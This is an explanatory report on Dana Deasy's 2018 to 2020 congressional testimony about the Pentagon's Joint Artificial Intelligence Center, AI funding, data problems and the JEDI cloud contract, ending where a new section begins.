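# Dana Deasy's congressional testimony on Pentagon artificial intelligence adoption, 2018 to 2020

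## Who was Dana Deasy, and when did he testify about AI?

Dana Deasy was chief information officer of the US Department of Defense from May 2018 to January 2021, responsible for information technology, cybersecurity and communications. In June 2018 the department put a new office under him, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), to speed up and coordinate the military's use of AI. Deasy testified about the center before the House and Senate Armed Services committees, which oversee the Pentagon and draft the annual defense authorization act. Members pressed him on the center's projects, money and staff, the state of the Pentagon's data, and whether the United States was losing ground to China.

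"AI" in these hearings mostly meant machine learning. Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, testified beside Deasy at the first hearing (transcript: House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, 2019). She said algorithms had become very good at classifying and predicting, if engineers could train them on very large amounts of data. The Pentagon's own example was Project Maven, an earlier effort that applied such software to drone imagery.

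### The post, and how AI came with it

In his prepared statement for that hearing, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, Deasy (2018) described the CIO as the secretary of defense's principal adviser on information management, IT, cybersecurity and communications. The job also covered satellite navigation and timing, the radio spectrum, and the systems for commanding nuclear forces. Deasy had come from JPMorgan Chase, where as global CIO he managed a budget of more than $9 billion and over 40,000 technologists. Before that, he held senior technology posts at BP, General Motors, Tyco, Siemens and Rockwell's space division. The Pentagon was his first job in government.

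The CIO's authority grew early in Deasy's tenure. In Section 909 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018, Congress let the CIO review and certify IT budgets across the department and set its IT standards. In spoken testimony in February 2019, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Cybersecurity, and Information Assurance* (2019), Deasy said these powers had taken effect on January 1 and covered a budget of more than $40 billion.

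In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee as a nominee in October 2019, Deasy explained that the secretary had delegated to him the job of integrating and fielding AI across the department (*Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Dana Deasy*, 2019). In a memo of June 27, 2018, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan had directed the CIO's office to establish the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). According to Deasy, the work was to deliver AI-enabled capabilities faster, spread their effect across the department, and synchronize the AI work already under way.

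The policy case for the JAIC was based on the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main statement of its military priorities. In his prepared statement, Deasy quoted the strategy's forecast that advances in AI "will change society and, ultimately, the character of war." He added that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages. Along with creating the JAIC, the department sent Congress its first AI strategy, as an annex to the National Defense Strategy.

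In August 2018, Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. In section 238, it ordered the Pentagon to coordinate its AI work, plan how AI would move from development into operational use, and assess its own readiness. Deasy liked to say that the JAIC "dovetailed" with section 238, which is fair as long as it's clear that the department had created the center by internal memo before the act passed, and then used it to meet the law's requirements.

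One of those demands changed Deasy's position. Under section 238, the deputy secretary named the JAIC's director, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan (not to be confused with Patrick Shanahan), as the senior official with principal responsibility for AI. By October 2019, the department-wide mandate for AI policy, oversight and fielding belonged to the JAIC director, who worked under the CIO, and no longer simply to the CIO. Deasy told senators in his advance policy answers that the department was still assessing whether its division of responsibilities suited this new mandate, and he promised Congress the assessment by the end of November.

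### The split with research and engineering

The Pentagon already had an office for new technology, led by Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. It included the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded AI research for decades. Representative James Langevin, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, had complained at a June 2018 roundtable of the department's "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI. In December he wanted to hear how the CIO and the research office divided the work.

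In a spoken answer, Porter sorted the organizations by time horizon. The JAIC worked on the near term, putting existing tools into use. The Defense Innovation Unit, which scouts commercial technology from offices in Silicon Valley, Austin and Boston, looked for opportunities 12 to 24 months out. DARPA looked further ahead, at hard problems that companies would not solve or had no market reason to solve. Its AI Next campaign had $2 billion over five years and aimed, among other things, to make AI systems harder to fool. As an example, Porter described a Berkeley team that put tape on a stop sign and caused an AI system to mistake it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

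The innovation unit was supposed to try a commercial product on a small scale and hand it to the JAIC. The JAIC would then expand its use and find out where it failed, and researchers would work on those failures next. In his spoken testimony, Deasy gave the example of predictive maintenance, which uses data to forecast when a helicopter or ship will need repair. The innovation unit had found products on the market, and the JAIC was going to build on them.

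In written answers from October 2019, Deasy also described the roles of the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who led on buying and supporting equipment, and the military services, which remained responsible for their own AI research, for integrating AI into their weapons, and for training their people. He wrote that with AI, as with other technologies, the Pentagon rarely puts one office in charge of everything from research to upkeep.

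Separating early research from fielding makes sense on paper, and it gives a reason for putting AI under an IT chief. The main constraints on fielding AI are computing capacity, data and common standards, which were the CIO's responsibility. Deasy called AI and the enterprise cloud, the rented computing meant to serve the whole department, "mutually reinforcing, mutually dependent undertakings." It is harder to judge from his testimony how well the split worked. In the same advance policy answers, he wrote that having one office do early research and another do fielding "has proven effective" for AI, but also that the department had not finished assessing whether responsibilities for AI were in the right places.

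### The hearings

Deasy's known appearances before the two committees fall into a short list, and only one of the hearings was wholly about AI.

| Date | Body | Subject | Other witnesses | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2018 | House subcommittee on emerging threats and capabilities | The Pentagon's AI organization, investments and uses | Lisa Porter | The whole hearing |
| January 29, 2019 | Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity | Cybersecurity policy and network architecture | Vice Adm. Nancy Norton, Brig. Gen. Dennis Crall | A side topic aloud, more in the written answers |
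| February 26, 2019 | House subcommittee on intelligence and emerging threats and capabilities | IT, cybersecurity and information assurance | Lisa Hershman, Brig. Gen. Dennis Crall | One topic among several |
| October 29, 2019 | Senate Armed Services Committee | His nomination as CIO | Lisa Hershman, Robert Sander | Several of the advance written questions |
| May 6, 2020 | Senate Armed Services Committee | A spectrum decision and its risk to GPS | Michael Griffin, Gen. John Raymond, Adm. Thad Allen (retired) | Not part of the stated subject |

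The December 2018 hearing, the only one Congress devoted to Deasy and AI, lasted an hour because floor votes cut off the second round of questions. By February, Democrats had taken control of the House. Langevin chaired the successor subcommittee, and Elise Stefanik, who had chaired the December hearing, was its senior Republican. Langevin named AI as one of six topics for that month's hearing, and much of the questioning was about cyber hiring and cloud computing. Stefanik returned to the JAIC late in the session, and she pressed harder than any other member.

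The Senate committee heard from Jack Shanahan, not Deasy, at its own AI hearing on March 12, 2019. Senators therefore never questioned the CIO at a hearing devoted to AI.

Deasy had already held the job for about seventeen months when the October hearing considered his confirmation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nominations -- Hershman -- Deasy -- Sander* (2019) lists him with the nominees for chief management officer of the Defense Department and general counsel of the Navy.

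Deasy's only known congressional appearance in 2020 was about GPS, not AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on a Federal Communications Commission decision in favor of the company Ligado (*Department of Defense Spectrum Policy*, 2020). Ligado's planned 5G network would use frequencies close to those of GPS (*SASC Hearing on FCC's Approval of Ligado and Impact on GPS*, SpacePolicyOnline.com, 2020), and Deasy (2020) introduced the subject of his prepared statement as the security risk to GPS. His known testimony on AI therefore falls between December 2018 and October 2019.

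### AI at the January 2019 cybersecurity hearing

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Enterprise-Wide Cybersecurity Policies and Architecture* (2020), the transcript of a January 29, 2019 hearing, contains a fair amount about AI, although its title doesn't mention the subject. Senator Joe Manchin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said in his opening remarks that the Pentagon had to work out how to apply AI and machine learning "to detect cyber intrusions" and to help its cyber forces work better and faster.

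Deasy made modest claims in his spoken answers. He told the chairman, Mike Rounds, that some early national mission initiatives (AI projects on problems shared by several services, run by the JAIC) involved looking at insider threats and anomalies in the department's networks. When Rounds asked about using AI to find weak points among defense contractors, Deasy replied, "We are literally just in discussions." Asked how far along the department was with machine learning, he said it was "still very much in the early days" and offered to brief the senator privately. Four weeks later he told the House subcommittee that the JAIC had identified two national mission initiatives so far, on maintenance and disaster relief, neither of which was a cyber project.

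Senator Richard Blumenthal cited a press account of the annual report by the Pentagon's testing office, which had found that the department did not fully understand how to counter threats from new technologies such as AI. He asked which AI systems were currently useful to the department and what was holding it back elsewhere. Deasy did not name any AI system in use. He said that the department's list of ten cyber priorities matched the report, and that AI depended on the cloud and modern communications.

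His prepared statement helps to explain why. The defenses he could give figures for were automated, such as sensors that took 7 million actions a day against web-based threats. The department had evaluated machine learning systems and was "working to integrate" them.

The written answers that followed the hearing are more specific:

- On insider threats, Deasy described a project by the Defense Security Service and the Army Analytics Group to build machine learning models from security clearance, background investigation and personnel records. The models would look for changes in an employee's behavior and keep the person's identity masked unless unmasking became "absolutely necessary." The JAIC planned to build on the project to find misused accounts.
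- On network defense, he listed the first three products that the JAIC intended: detection of novel events, detection of misused user accounts, and network mapping for cyber forces.
- On the AI strategy, he reported that only the Marine Corps had finished its annex. The other services were still drafting theirs.
- On spending, Senator Martin Heinrich asked how much the department had put into AI over the previous three years, by account and line item. Deasy gave no figure, because the department had not tracked AI separately. His office had told components to start reporting their AI budget requests only on December 4, 2018.

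In the last answer, Deasy could not give the Senate a baseline for measuring the growth of Pentagon AI spending in these years.

### What each kind of testimony is worth

Deasy's words reached Congress in four forms, some of which are better evidence of his own views than others. A prepared statement is submitted for the hearing record and gives the institution's position. The one for January 2019 bears the heading "on Behalf of the Department of Defense." At the hearing, the witness delivers a shorter version, usually in about five minutes. Deasy's prepared statement for December 2018 included a passage on ethics and safety and a rule that the JAIC would coordinate all AI projects above $15 million. He left both out of his spoken opening, probably because of limited time rather than reluctance.

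Spoken answers are the least scripted part of testimony, so they show what a witness brings up unprompted, though they are imprecise and sometimes stray from the question, as Blumenthal found. In December, Deasy said the biggest difference he had noticed after coming from private industry was "clock speed." In January, when a senator asked what needed to change in the way the Pentagon buys technology, he answered, "it's one word: speed." He made the same point to two different committees, which suggests he believed it.

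Questions for the record are written questions that members send after a hearing, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. These answers are the best source for dates and project names but a poor one for personal views. One of Deasy's January answers, on Chinese investment in AI, begins "I agree with the DOD CIO," although Deasy was the DOD CIO. Norton's reply to the same question discusses hackathons and prize competitions rather than China, and it matches Deasy's answer to the next question almost word for word. Staff evidently drafted these replies and moved blocks of text between witnesses.

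Before his confirmation hearing, Deasy answered the advance policy questions sent to nominees, in a document that runs to 37 pages. Nominees have good reason to avoid a quarrel, and Deasy wrote several times that he saw no need to change who was responsible for what, which makes his admissions more telling. Asked which opportunities the department had failed to exploit during his time as CIO, he named the enterprise cloud first, and then wrote that the Pentagon was "still in the early days of fielding AI through the JAIC."

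## What did he say the Joint AI Center would do, and what did lawmakers doubt?

In December 2018, Deasy said the JAIC would run a few AI projects of its own and bring some order to the hundreds that the services and agencies already had. Lawmakers had few objections to the center's own projects beyond their small size. They were more doubtful about the coordination, and Elise Stefanik asked about it at both House hearings.

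### Two types of project and a $15 million threshold

In his December prepared statement to the House Armed Services Committee, Deasy sorted AI projects by who would run them. A national mission initiative addressed a pressing problem, in operations or business reform, that no single service could solve. The JAIC would usually lead it, with a team of its own staff and specialists on loan from the rest of the department. A component mission initiative addressed a problem inside one service or agency. That component would organize and run it, while the JAIC helped with software tools, cloud services and contacts in industry and universities. In his February prepared statement to the same committee, Deasy said the JAIC could also help with funding.

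He also wanted each early project to add to a common foundation of shared data, reusable tools and software libraries, standards, and cloud services that later projects could use. A team trying to predict engine failures could then start from an earlier team's data tools and test methods instead of building its own. The center had only about 30 people, so it had no other realistic way to affect the whole Pentagon.

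Deasy wrote in the December statement that the JAIC would coordinate all Pentagon AI projects above $15 million, but would not control how the services ran or paid for theirs. Coordination meant getting the projects to use common tools, handle data well, test rigorously and follow shared technical standards. He expected the JAIC to take a greater role "over time, when properly resourced."

Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, repeated the rule three months later in a prepared statement, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), but added the word "annually" to the $15 million threshold. A five-year project costing $50 million would come under the rule if the threshold meant total cost, but not if it meant cost per year.

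On either reading, the JAIC could advise a service but could not make it change its plans. As CIO, Deasy had a stronger tool, the power to refuse to certify a component's IT budget. In his October 2019 written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he called this one of his most effective tools, though he was writing about outdated IT systems, not AI.

### Black Hawks, wildfires and floods

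In spoken testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in February 2019, Deasy explained how the Joint AI Center chose its first national mission initiative. He wanted a problem that all the services shared and that had usable data. The Pentagon spent a great deal on maintenance, much of it on aircraft, and he said all the services used the H-60 Black Hawk helicopter.

In the desert, a helicopter's engines take in sand, which turns to glass in the heat and wears the engines down. The JAIC would train a machine learning model on the data that the helicopter's sensors record as this happens, so that it could recognize the signs of glass forming. When new data showed the same signs, the model would flag the engine, and mechanics could repair it early. Deasy introduced the idea with the words "what if," which suggests that the project was still at an early stage.

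The prepared statement from December gave more practical reasons for starting there. The Army and its special operations forces had enough H-60 data to train algorithms, the return on investment would be easy to define, and Secretary of Defense James Mattis had told the services to get more of their equipment ready for use.

The disaster relief project used images instead of sensor readings. Deasy said in February that people had to go out and look for the edge of a wildfire. The JAIC wanted software to find that edge in aerial images, work out where it was moving, and show it on a firefighter's handheld device. After a hurricane, similar software would search images of a large area for flooding, estimate how high the water was, and identify people and property at risk.

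Fires and floods are not core military problems, and Deasy's case for the project depended on reusing its algorithms. He said algorithms trained to find fire lines would help with floods, and that the JAIC could then apply them to other missions inside the department, which he called "the value of JAIC."

In December, Deasy's fellow witness Lisa Porter had cautioned the House Armed Services Committee in her spoken opening that AI systems trained on one type of data typically do poorly on another. For example, algorithms trained on internet images underperform on drone or satellite imagery. A model that finds fire lines would therefore need new data and new training before it could find anything else. The tools for labeling images, training models and testing them carry over more easily. Deasy's prepared statement was closer to this point, describing the disaster project as reusing tools and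 lessons from Project Maven.

### Was the United States behind China?

Stefanik opened the questioning in December by saying she read "headline after headline" about America's coming defeat in AI. She cited China's plan to build an AI sector worth $150 billion by 2030 and asked whether the United States was already behind.

"Right now we are actually ahead," Porter replied, but she said the country was "in danger of losing that leadership position." Stefanik interrupted to ask how anyone could measure that. Porter pointed to academic talent, where she said even the Chinese saw the United States, Britain and Canada as having quite a lead. She credited decades of funding by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and a private sector that quickly turned research into products. Her argument was reasonable, but she offered no figures to support it.

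In February, after Deasy described the JAIC's helicopter and disaster projects, Stefanik asked whether they would let the United States keep pace with China. She called both important but said their scope was "quite limited" compared with China's investment.

Deasy conceded that the two projects "aren't going to solve for what you are bringing up" and said the JAIC would need a series of national mission initiatives in different areas. Citing Porter's December testimony (the transcript calls her "Dr. Portis"), he said China might be investing significantly more, but the United States still held the majority of AI talent. Porter had not said "majority," and she had included Britain and Canada in the lead she described. Deasy also left out her warning that the lead was at risk.

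The written answers after the February hearing were less reassuring. Representative Michael Conaway asked whether Chinese investment in AI worried the witnesses, and the reply under Deasy's name gave three reasons for concern: the scale and focus of the spending, Beijing's power to make private companies help its military, and Chinese military leaders' stated aim of closing the gap with the United States. Brig. Gen. Dennis Crall's reply included numbers, which Porter's had not. China ranked first in the quantity and citations of AI research papers, he wrote, and held more AI patents than the United States and Japan. He added that the Chinese government had admitted in a white paper to weaknesses in technical standards, software platforms, semiconductors and top talent, agreeing with Porter on the last.

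### How would hundreds of projects fit together?

Stefanik first asked about the Pentagon's existing AI projects in December. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary, had told the committee there were hundreds, and she wanted to know how Deasy would integrate them into the JAIC. In his spoken reply, Deasy questioned the count, saying some of the programs were closer to business analytics than to true machine learning. He promised that the JAIC would reduce duplicated tools and processes, and gave predictive maintenance as an example. He did not describe how a project in the Navy, for example, would come into contact with the center.

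Stefanik asked again in February and got a franker answer: "there is not a significant amount going on inside of JAIC to integrate" the individual projects. Deasy said integration would come later, through an enterprise cloud that all the projects could use. Stefanik said she understood the importance of cloud and data, but a joint center that failed to integrate hundreds of other AI projects was not a whole-of-department approach, and she would keep asking about it.

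Her last question was how Deasy was identifying true AI in the budget request for fiscal year 2020. "AI is a very shiny object," she said, and costs would soar if the Pentagon labeled everything as AI. Deasy said his office was working with the services on how to define and categorize AI, but he gave no figures or test. He then returned to her previous question and said the JAIC was "integrating at a rapid rate," only minutes after saying that it was doing little. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The earlier one is more believable because it was a direct answer to a direct question.

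Deasy also made the $15 million rule sound stronger than it had in December. He now said component projects above a certain value had to go through the JAIC, which would "validate" that they were set up properly. That suggests a power to approve projects, while his prepared statement in December had described common standards but no control over projects.

### The start date and the number of projects

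Deasy defended the JAIC's progress by saying how young it was, but he gave its age differently at different times.

- In both prepared statements, he dated its establishment to June 2018, the month of the founding memo.
- In December, he told the House subcommittee that he had recently announced at an industry event that the JAIC was "up and running and open for business."
- In February, he said aloud that "we just literally started this up in late December," and that producing two national mission initiatives in about 60 days showed how quickly the center was working.

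The February version conflicts with Deasy's earlier testimony. He had described both projects to the same committee on December 11, before the start date he gave in February. The disaster work had begun even earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted in its report on the December hearing that a JAIC team had worked with disaster responders during Hurricane Florence, in September 2018, on a prototype for finding people and assessing damage. Deasy may have been counting from when money and staff arrived, since he also said in February that the center's initial funding had come toward the end of 2018, but the two projects had still taken longer than 60 days.

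The list of projects also shrank, from four in December to two by February. In his December prepared statement, Deasy gave the helicopter and disaster projects, intelligence imagery (which included Project Maven) and network defense as examples of early mission initiatives. In March, Jack Shanahan told senators that the network defense initiative was planned for fiscal year 2020.

Deasy's figure for the department's AI projects is also doubtful. Near the end of the February exchange, he assured Stefanik that "we are not ignoring 300," though she had said "hundreds." He may have carried the number over from a discussion of cloud computing earlier that afternoon, when Langevin spoke of more than 300 cloud initiatives and Deasy answered at length about "those 300." MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, put the number of AI projects at roughly 600 in its report on the December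 hearing. It also reported that the JAIC had brought them "under one roof," which Deasy's February answer contradicts.

### The money

In written answers to senators in October 2019, Deasy said the president's budget for fiscal year 2020 included "$268M in additional funds for the JAIC." He gave this as an example of how his new power to certify budgets had shifted spending.

The amount is right, but "additional" is a little misleading. When the Pentagon published the request in March 2019, Inside Defense reported $268 million for the JAIC as part of $927 million for AI and machine learning. So this was the center's whole request, not an increase on top of an existing budget. The JAIC had some money before then, though FedScoop's *White House looks to fund DOD's Joint AI Center* described the 2020 request as the first big investment in it.

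Most of the money was for research and development. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's IT, requested $208.8 million for the JAIC in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The agency listed no funding for the center in 2018 or 2019, and explained the increase as a transfer of the center from the CIO's office to the agency's budget. The remaining $59 million or so was probably for operations and maintenance, which the center's request for the following year also included.

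Although Deasy was telling Congress that the center would grow, the agency's plan set aside only $34.1 million a year for its research from 2021 to 2024, a fall of more than 80 percent. That plan did not last, and Shanahan said the department was asking for $290 million for the JAIC for 2021, according to Inside Defense. He also said Congress had appropriated $242 million for fiscal year 2020, which was about a tenth less than the request Deasy cited.

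Stefanik's worry about labels proved justified. The Pentagon put its 2020 request for AI and machine learning at $927 million, but Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* counted $4 billion in AI-related research and development in the same budget, about four times as much. It also found that the number of AI-related programs had grown sharply in a year, and raised the question of whether agencies were inflating their AI spending to improve their chances of funding. The total depended on how AI was defined, and Deasy had told Stefanik that his office was still working on the definition.

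### What came of the projects

The best early results came from the Defense Innovation Unit, not the JAIC. Michael Brown, the unit's director, described them in a prepared statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2019. His staff had spent six months testing maintenance software from a commercial airline supplier on the E-3 Sentry, an Air Force radar plane. They compared the software's predictions for individual parts with what had happened to those parts. The results pointed to a possible 28 percent cut in unscheduled maintenance across six of the plane's subsystems, and more than 32 percent across ten subsystems of the C-5 transport. These were projections, but they suggest that the idea behind the helicopter project was sound.

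The unit had also run a public contest in 2018 for software that identifies objects in overhead images. Brown wrote that the best entries were 300 percent more accurate than the government's baseline, and that responders used the winning algorithm after Hurricane Florence to find flooded areas and impassable roads. His account is the strongest evidence for Deasy's disaster project, and for having the innovation unit try out products and the JAIC spread them.

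In October 2019 Deasy wrote that the first helicopter results from Special Operations Command were "promising," but he gave no number. He was more specific about a newer project, a tool that checked certain Pentagon forms for compliance. The department's management office estimated that the tool would save tens of thousands of hours of staff work.

The JAIC's priorities were moving toward the kind of work Stefanik had found missing. Shanahan told senators in March that the center was planning a fiscal year 2020 initiative aimed at rival military powers. By August, he was predicting a "breakout year," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon AI Leader Optimistic About More Money, New Projects in 2020*. The JAIC's largest effort would be in maneuver and fires, the military's terms for moving forces and attacking targets, and would include work on swarming systems and faster targeting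 decisions.

### What became of the center

The doubts about coordination lasted longer. In December 2018, the JAIC commissioned a study from RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to help meet section 238's requirement that the Pentagon assess its readiness for AI. RAND found a serious mismatch between the center's responsibilities and its authority, "making it exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed," as quoted by Breaking Defense. FedScoop reported that RAND also found that the department had no baselines or metrics for its AI goals and that the JAIC needed more authority and better "visibility." The center could hardly integrate the department's AI projects without knowing about all of them.

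*The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), RAND's summary of its study, recommended matching authority and resources to the task, a five-year plan for the JAIC with measurable goals, and regular reviews of all Pentagon spending on AI. The JAIC had asked for the study and would have welcomed a finding that it needed more power. But RAND's finding agrees with what Deasy had conceded to Stefanik in February. He had also written in his October answers that he would ask Congress for new legal authorities for coordinating AI if he needed them.

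Congress strengthened the JAIC by moving it out from under the CIO and having its director report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. It made this change in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law in the month Deasy left the Pentagon. In 2022, the department merged the JAIC with its chief data officer's staff and a team of software specialists to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed the department's AI strategies, inventory of AI projects and internal collaboration, and concluded that the department could make fuller use of leading practices for collaboration.

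In August 2025, the Pentagon put the new office under the under secretary for research and engineering, where it remained at the start of 2026. The move made the research office responsible both for future AI and for putting AI into use. Seven years earlier, Deasy and Porter had defended splitting that work, with the research office handling the first part and the CIO the second.

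## Why did he say data, cloud and buying rules were slowing AI down?

Deasy told the House Armed Services Committee in December 2018 that people had asked him, soon after the JAIC's launch, what its earliest stumbling blocks would be. He had answered that data would keep "hitting us over and over again" as the first few applications came out. His remedy was an enterprise cloud. He also partly blamed the way the Pentagon buys technology and, later, its culture.

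### Scattered data and the case for a cloud

Someone has to find the examples that a machine learning model trains on, check them, and put them in a form that software can read. The Pentagon's data was spread across many systems. At the February 2019 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee, Stefanik said the department had more than 1,800 business systems, thousands of data centers and about 65 chief information officers.

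Deasy often spoke of finding the "single source of the truth," meaning the record that everyone accepts as correct when several versions exist. If a squadron and a repair depot hold different histories of the same engine, for example, engineers have to decide which one to train a model on. He said in December that the department also had to work out how to take in data, what formats it used, and whether it contained duplicates. A cloud would provide the capacity to bring the data together, but the formats would still differ. The JAIC would therefore have to specify tools for handling audio, images, text and tables, and set standards for the data that new systems produced.

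The other half of Deasy's argument was about computing power. In December, Langevin asked how much of the department's difficulty came from AI technology itself and how much from a lack of infrastructure. Deasy spoke mostly about infrastructure, saying that AI needed massive amounts of computing and storage and that he wanted an enterprise cloud to supply both on demand.

In February, he explained the benefits of cloud computing to Representative Michael Waltz, a Florida Republican. The Pentagon took months to bring in, test and set up computers for a new need, while a cloud could provide them in hours. The department also had to buy enough hardware for its busiest moments. On a cloud, a program can use more computing power as its work grows and release it afterwards, which Deasy called elasticity. This suits machine learning because training a model takes a lot of computing power, but only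 until the training ends. He added that software written for the cloud could switch to other resources when something failed.

Deasy said in December that clouds also had to work at the "tactical edge," where troops are fighting and their connections may be poor or under attack. Otherwise, troops might not be able to use a model trained in a large data center.

His best example came from a trip to Afghanistan, which he described in spoken testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations* (2019). He had watched an operator use one system to identify an adversary, another to decide what to do, and a third to see where American assets were. The story shows the problem with scattered data, though a person was combining the information and no AI was involved.

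Deasy said AI and cloud adoption were "mutually dependent" and gave several reasons why AI needed the cloud, but he didn't explain why the cloud needed AI. He also conceded in February that "cloud itself does not do a whole lot" until people put data on it.

Porter was less convinced in December that gathering more data was the answer. DARPA wanted algorithms that needed less of it. She described 16 recent awards of about $1 million each for building physics into machine learning so that models could learn from fewer examples. DARPA had made the awards within 90 days of announcing the idea. Bringing data together would make it more useful, but would also make it a more attractive target. Porter warned that adversaries would try to tamper with training data so that a model learned the wrong thing.

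Another difficulty, which Deasy did not raise, was that much of the data was not his to manage. Congress had given responsibility for business data to the chief management officer, Lisa Hershman. In February, she compared the arrangement to a room in which her office owned everything visible, including the plug, and the CIO managed the outlet and the wiring behind it. She had hired the department's first chief data officer, but in October Deasy told the Senate Armed Services Committee in a written answer that the department was still deciding where that job belonged.

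### Who owns the data and the algorithms?

Langevin asked Deasy in December what he was doing to ensure that the Pentagon "owns data collected under its authorities." Ownership matters because a contractor that controls the data from a weapon or a sensor can limit who else trains software on it. Deasy replied by talking about formats, standards and the cloud. "You didn't answer my question," Langevin told him, and asked again. He also asked whether the department used public data sets and had trouble getting data that others owned.

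Deasy said it was too early to tell, since no JAIC program was using public data yet. He agreed that the department needed clear rules early on about who owns data, including data from intelligence agencies and partners. But he said the JAIC would take these questions "on a case-by-case basis" and develop policy from what it learned. Deasy did not name any current efforts, which Langevin had asked about, but Langevin said he was glad the department was thinking about the matter.

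Representative Ralph Abraham, a physician and Louisiana Republican, assumed that companies owned the algorithms they built, and Deasy confirmed this for some of the commercial products in Project Maven. The JAIC would use a mixture of its own software and its partners'. Abraham recalled a patent dispute over a drug developed by a Department of Veterans Affairs doctor, and urged Deasy to settle the ownership rules before anyone wrote the algorithms. His advice was sounder than a case-by-case approach, because the Pentagon has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract and much less once it depends on the product.

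In October 2019, Senator Dan Sullivan asked Deasy what Congress should do about companies such as Google that declined Pentagon AI work but did business in China. In his spoken answer, Deasy said the department needed to be more thoughtful about the intellectual property language in its contracts. He said it should require companies to keep Pentagon data, and the systems they built for the Pentagon, separate from their work in China. That separation would protect the data but would not settle who owned it.

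### The fight over JEDI

Deasy wanted a cloud called the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), under a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years that the Pentagon planned to give to a single company. In his February prepared statement to the House Armed Services Committee, he described it as a "pathfinder" from which the department would learn how to run an enterprise cloud. Other clouds would remain for special needs, but anyone who wanted one would have to explain to the CIO why the general-purpose cloud would not meet their needs.

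Waltz asked in February what the Pentagon was losing while JEDI was delayed. Deasy said the biggest loss was the chance to bring data together on a common platform. He said the military services could not wait and would keep building separate environments, which he did not think would benefit the department in the long run.

The department already had more than 300 cloud projects, and Langevin asked how JEDI related to them. Deasy said that many could move to JEDI, but he didn't want to hold up work that people needed. He would start redirecting the newer projects about 60 days before JEDI was ready. Langevin then asked what share of the department's cloud needs were unique and what share were common. Deasy did not answer that question, but estimated that 85 to 90 percent of future applications could go onto either type of cloud. Moving many of the existing applications would take too long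 and be too expensive.

Langevin was also annoyed that the subcommittee had learned from news reports the week before about a possible conflict of interest in the JEDI program. Deasy accepted that he had not got back to Langevin quickly enough. He said he had been waiting for the Justice Department to tell him what he could disclose, and he promised to do better.

Conaway's written questions were the most searching on the choice of a single provider. The written answers under Deasy's name made three main points:

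- On competition, JEDI would host most systems, but the department would need other clouds too. Moving software onto them would create work for smaller companies.
- On security, using one provider did not mean keeping everything in one physical place. The provider would isolate data according to its sensitivity, and each additional provider would bring more connections for the department to defend.
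- On diversity, several providers offered more choice and more locations, but made the whole arrangement more complex to secure.

These answers are reasonable, but they don't address a flaw in the provider's own software or staff that affects all its locations at once. Conaway had also asked about this and whether it was being assessed. The reply mentioned a continuous, department-wide review of cloud risks but gave no findings.

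Senators returned to the subject at Deasy's nomination hearing on October 29, four days after the Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft. Mazie Hirono asked about the danger of keeping top secret, classified and unclassified data with one provider. Deasy answered that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped design the security requirements, and that the NSA would test the system by trying to break in. Angus King compared JEDI with American election systems, which he thought had been hard to attack in 2018 because they were diffuse.

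Deasy told Mike Rounds that Afghanistan had convinced him the department was right to put in "a single cloud" that integrated data at all classification levels. Later that morning, he told King, "We are not moving to a single cloud," and said the department had awarded ten separate cloud contracts in two years. King had good reason to be confused, though both statements can be true if Deasy meant that one of several clouds would handle all classification levels.

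The senators were also concerned about President Trump's hostility to Amazon, the losing bidder. Jack Reed asked how the department had protected the competition from political influence. Deasy said about 50 civil servants had evaluated the bids in separate teams, and the department had kept their names secret throughout. King asked for a categorical assurance that the White House had not influenced the result. Deasy said he felt "very confident" that nobody had influenced the team, which was a narrower and more careful answer than King had requested.

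### Planning 90 days ahead

Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, told Deasy in December 2018 that technology was often two or three years out of date by the time the Pentagon fielded it, and asked whether the buying rules needed to change. Deasy said they did. The Pentagon's process often required officials to describe a project one, two or three years ahead, but he was only trying to settle the next 90 to 120 days. With what he called a "startup mentality," he wanted to try a product, find out where it fell short, and go back to the market quickly.

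This is how software companies commonly work, and it fits machine learning, where nobody knows how well a model will perform until they try it on real data. But Deasy did not name a rule that Congress should change. Bacon had also asked about requirements, the formal statements of what the military needs. A company had told him that the Pentagon ignored its new technology because no requirement for it existed. Deasy answered the question about buying first, and Stefanik moved on to the next round before anyone answered the one about requirements.

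In written answers from October 2019, Deasy said the biggest obstacles to adopting new technologies, including AI, were "organizational and cultural barriers." He had seen established organizations in private industry resist changes that disrupted how they worked. One example was security accreditation, the process officials use to approve software for military networks. Developers improve AI systems through frequent small updates, and Deasy wanted a process that let them do this continuously. He also asked for more flexible budgets for later years, so the department could fund whichever applications turned out best.

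In another answer in the same document, Deasy listed talent, data, culture and budgeting as major challenges for AI. He did not include the cloud, although he had named it as the biggest missed opportunity of his tenure and blamed unspecified "obstacles" for the delay. He also wrote that after awarding the contract, the department would have to update its security standards and streamline the old processes that had slowed the move to the cloud. So the cultural problem would remain after the purchase and could slow the department's use of the cloud.

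### AI without JEDI

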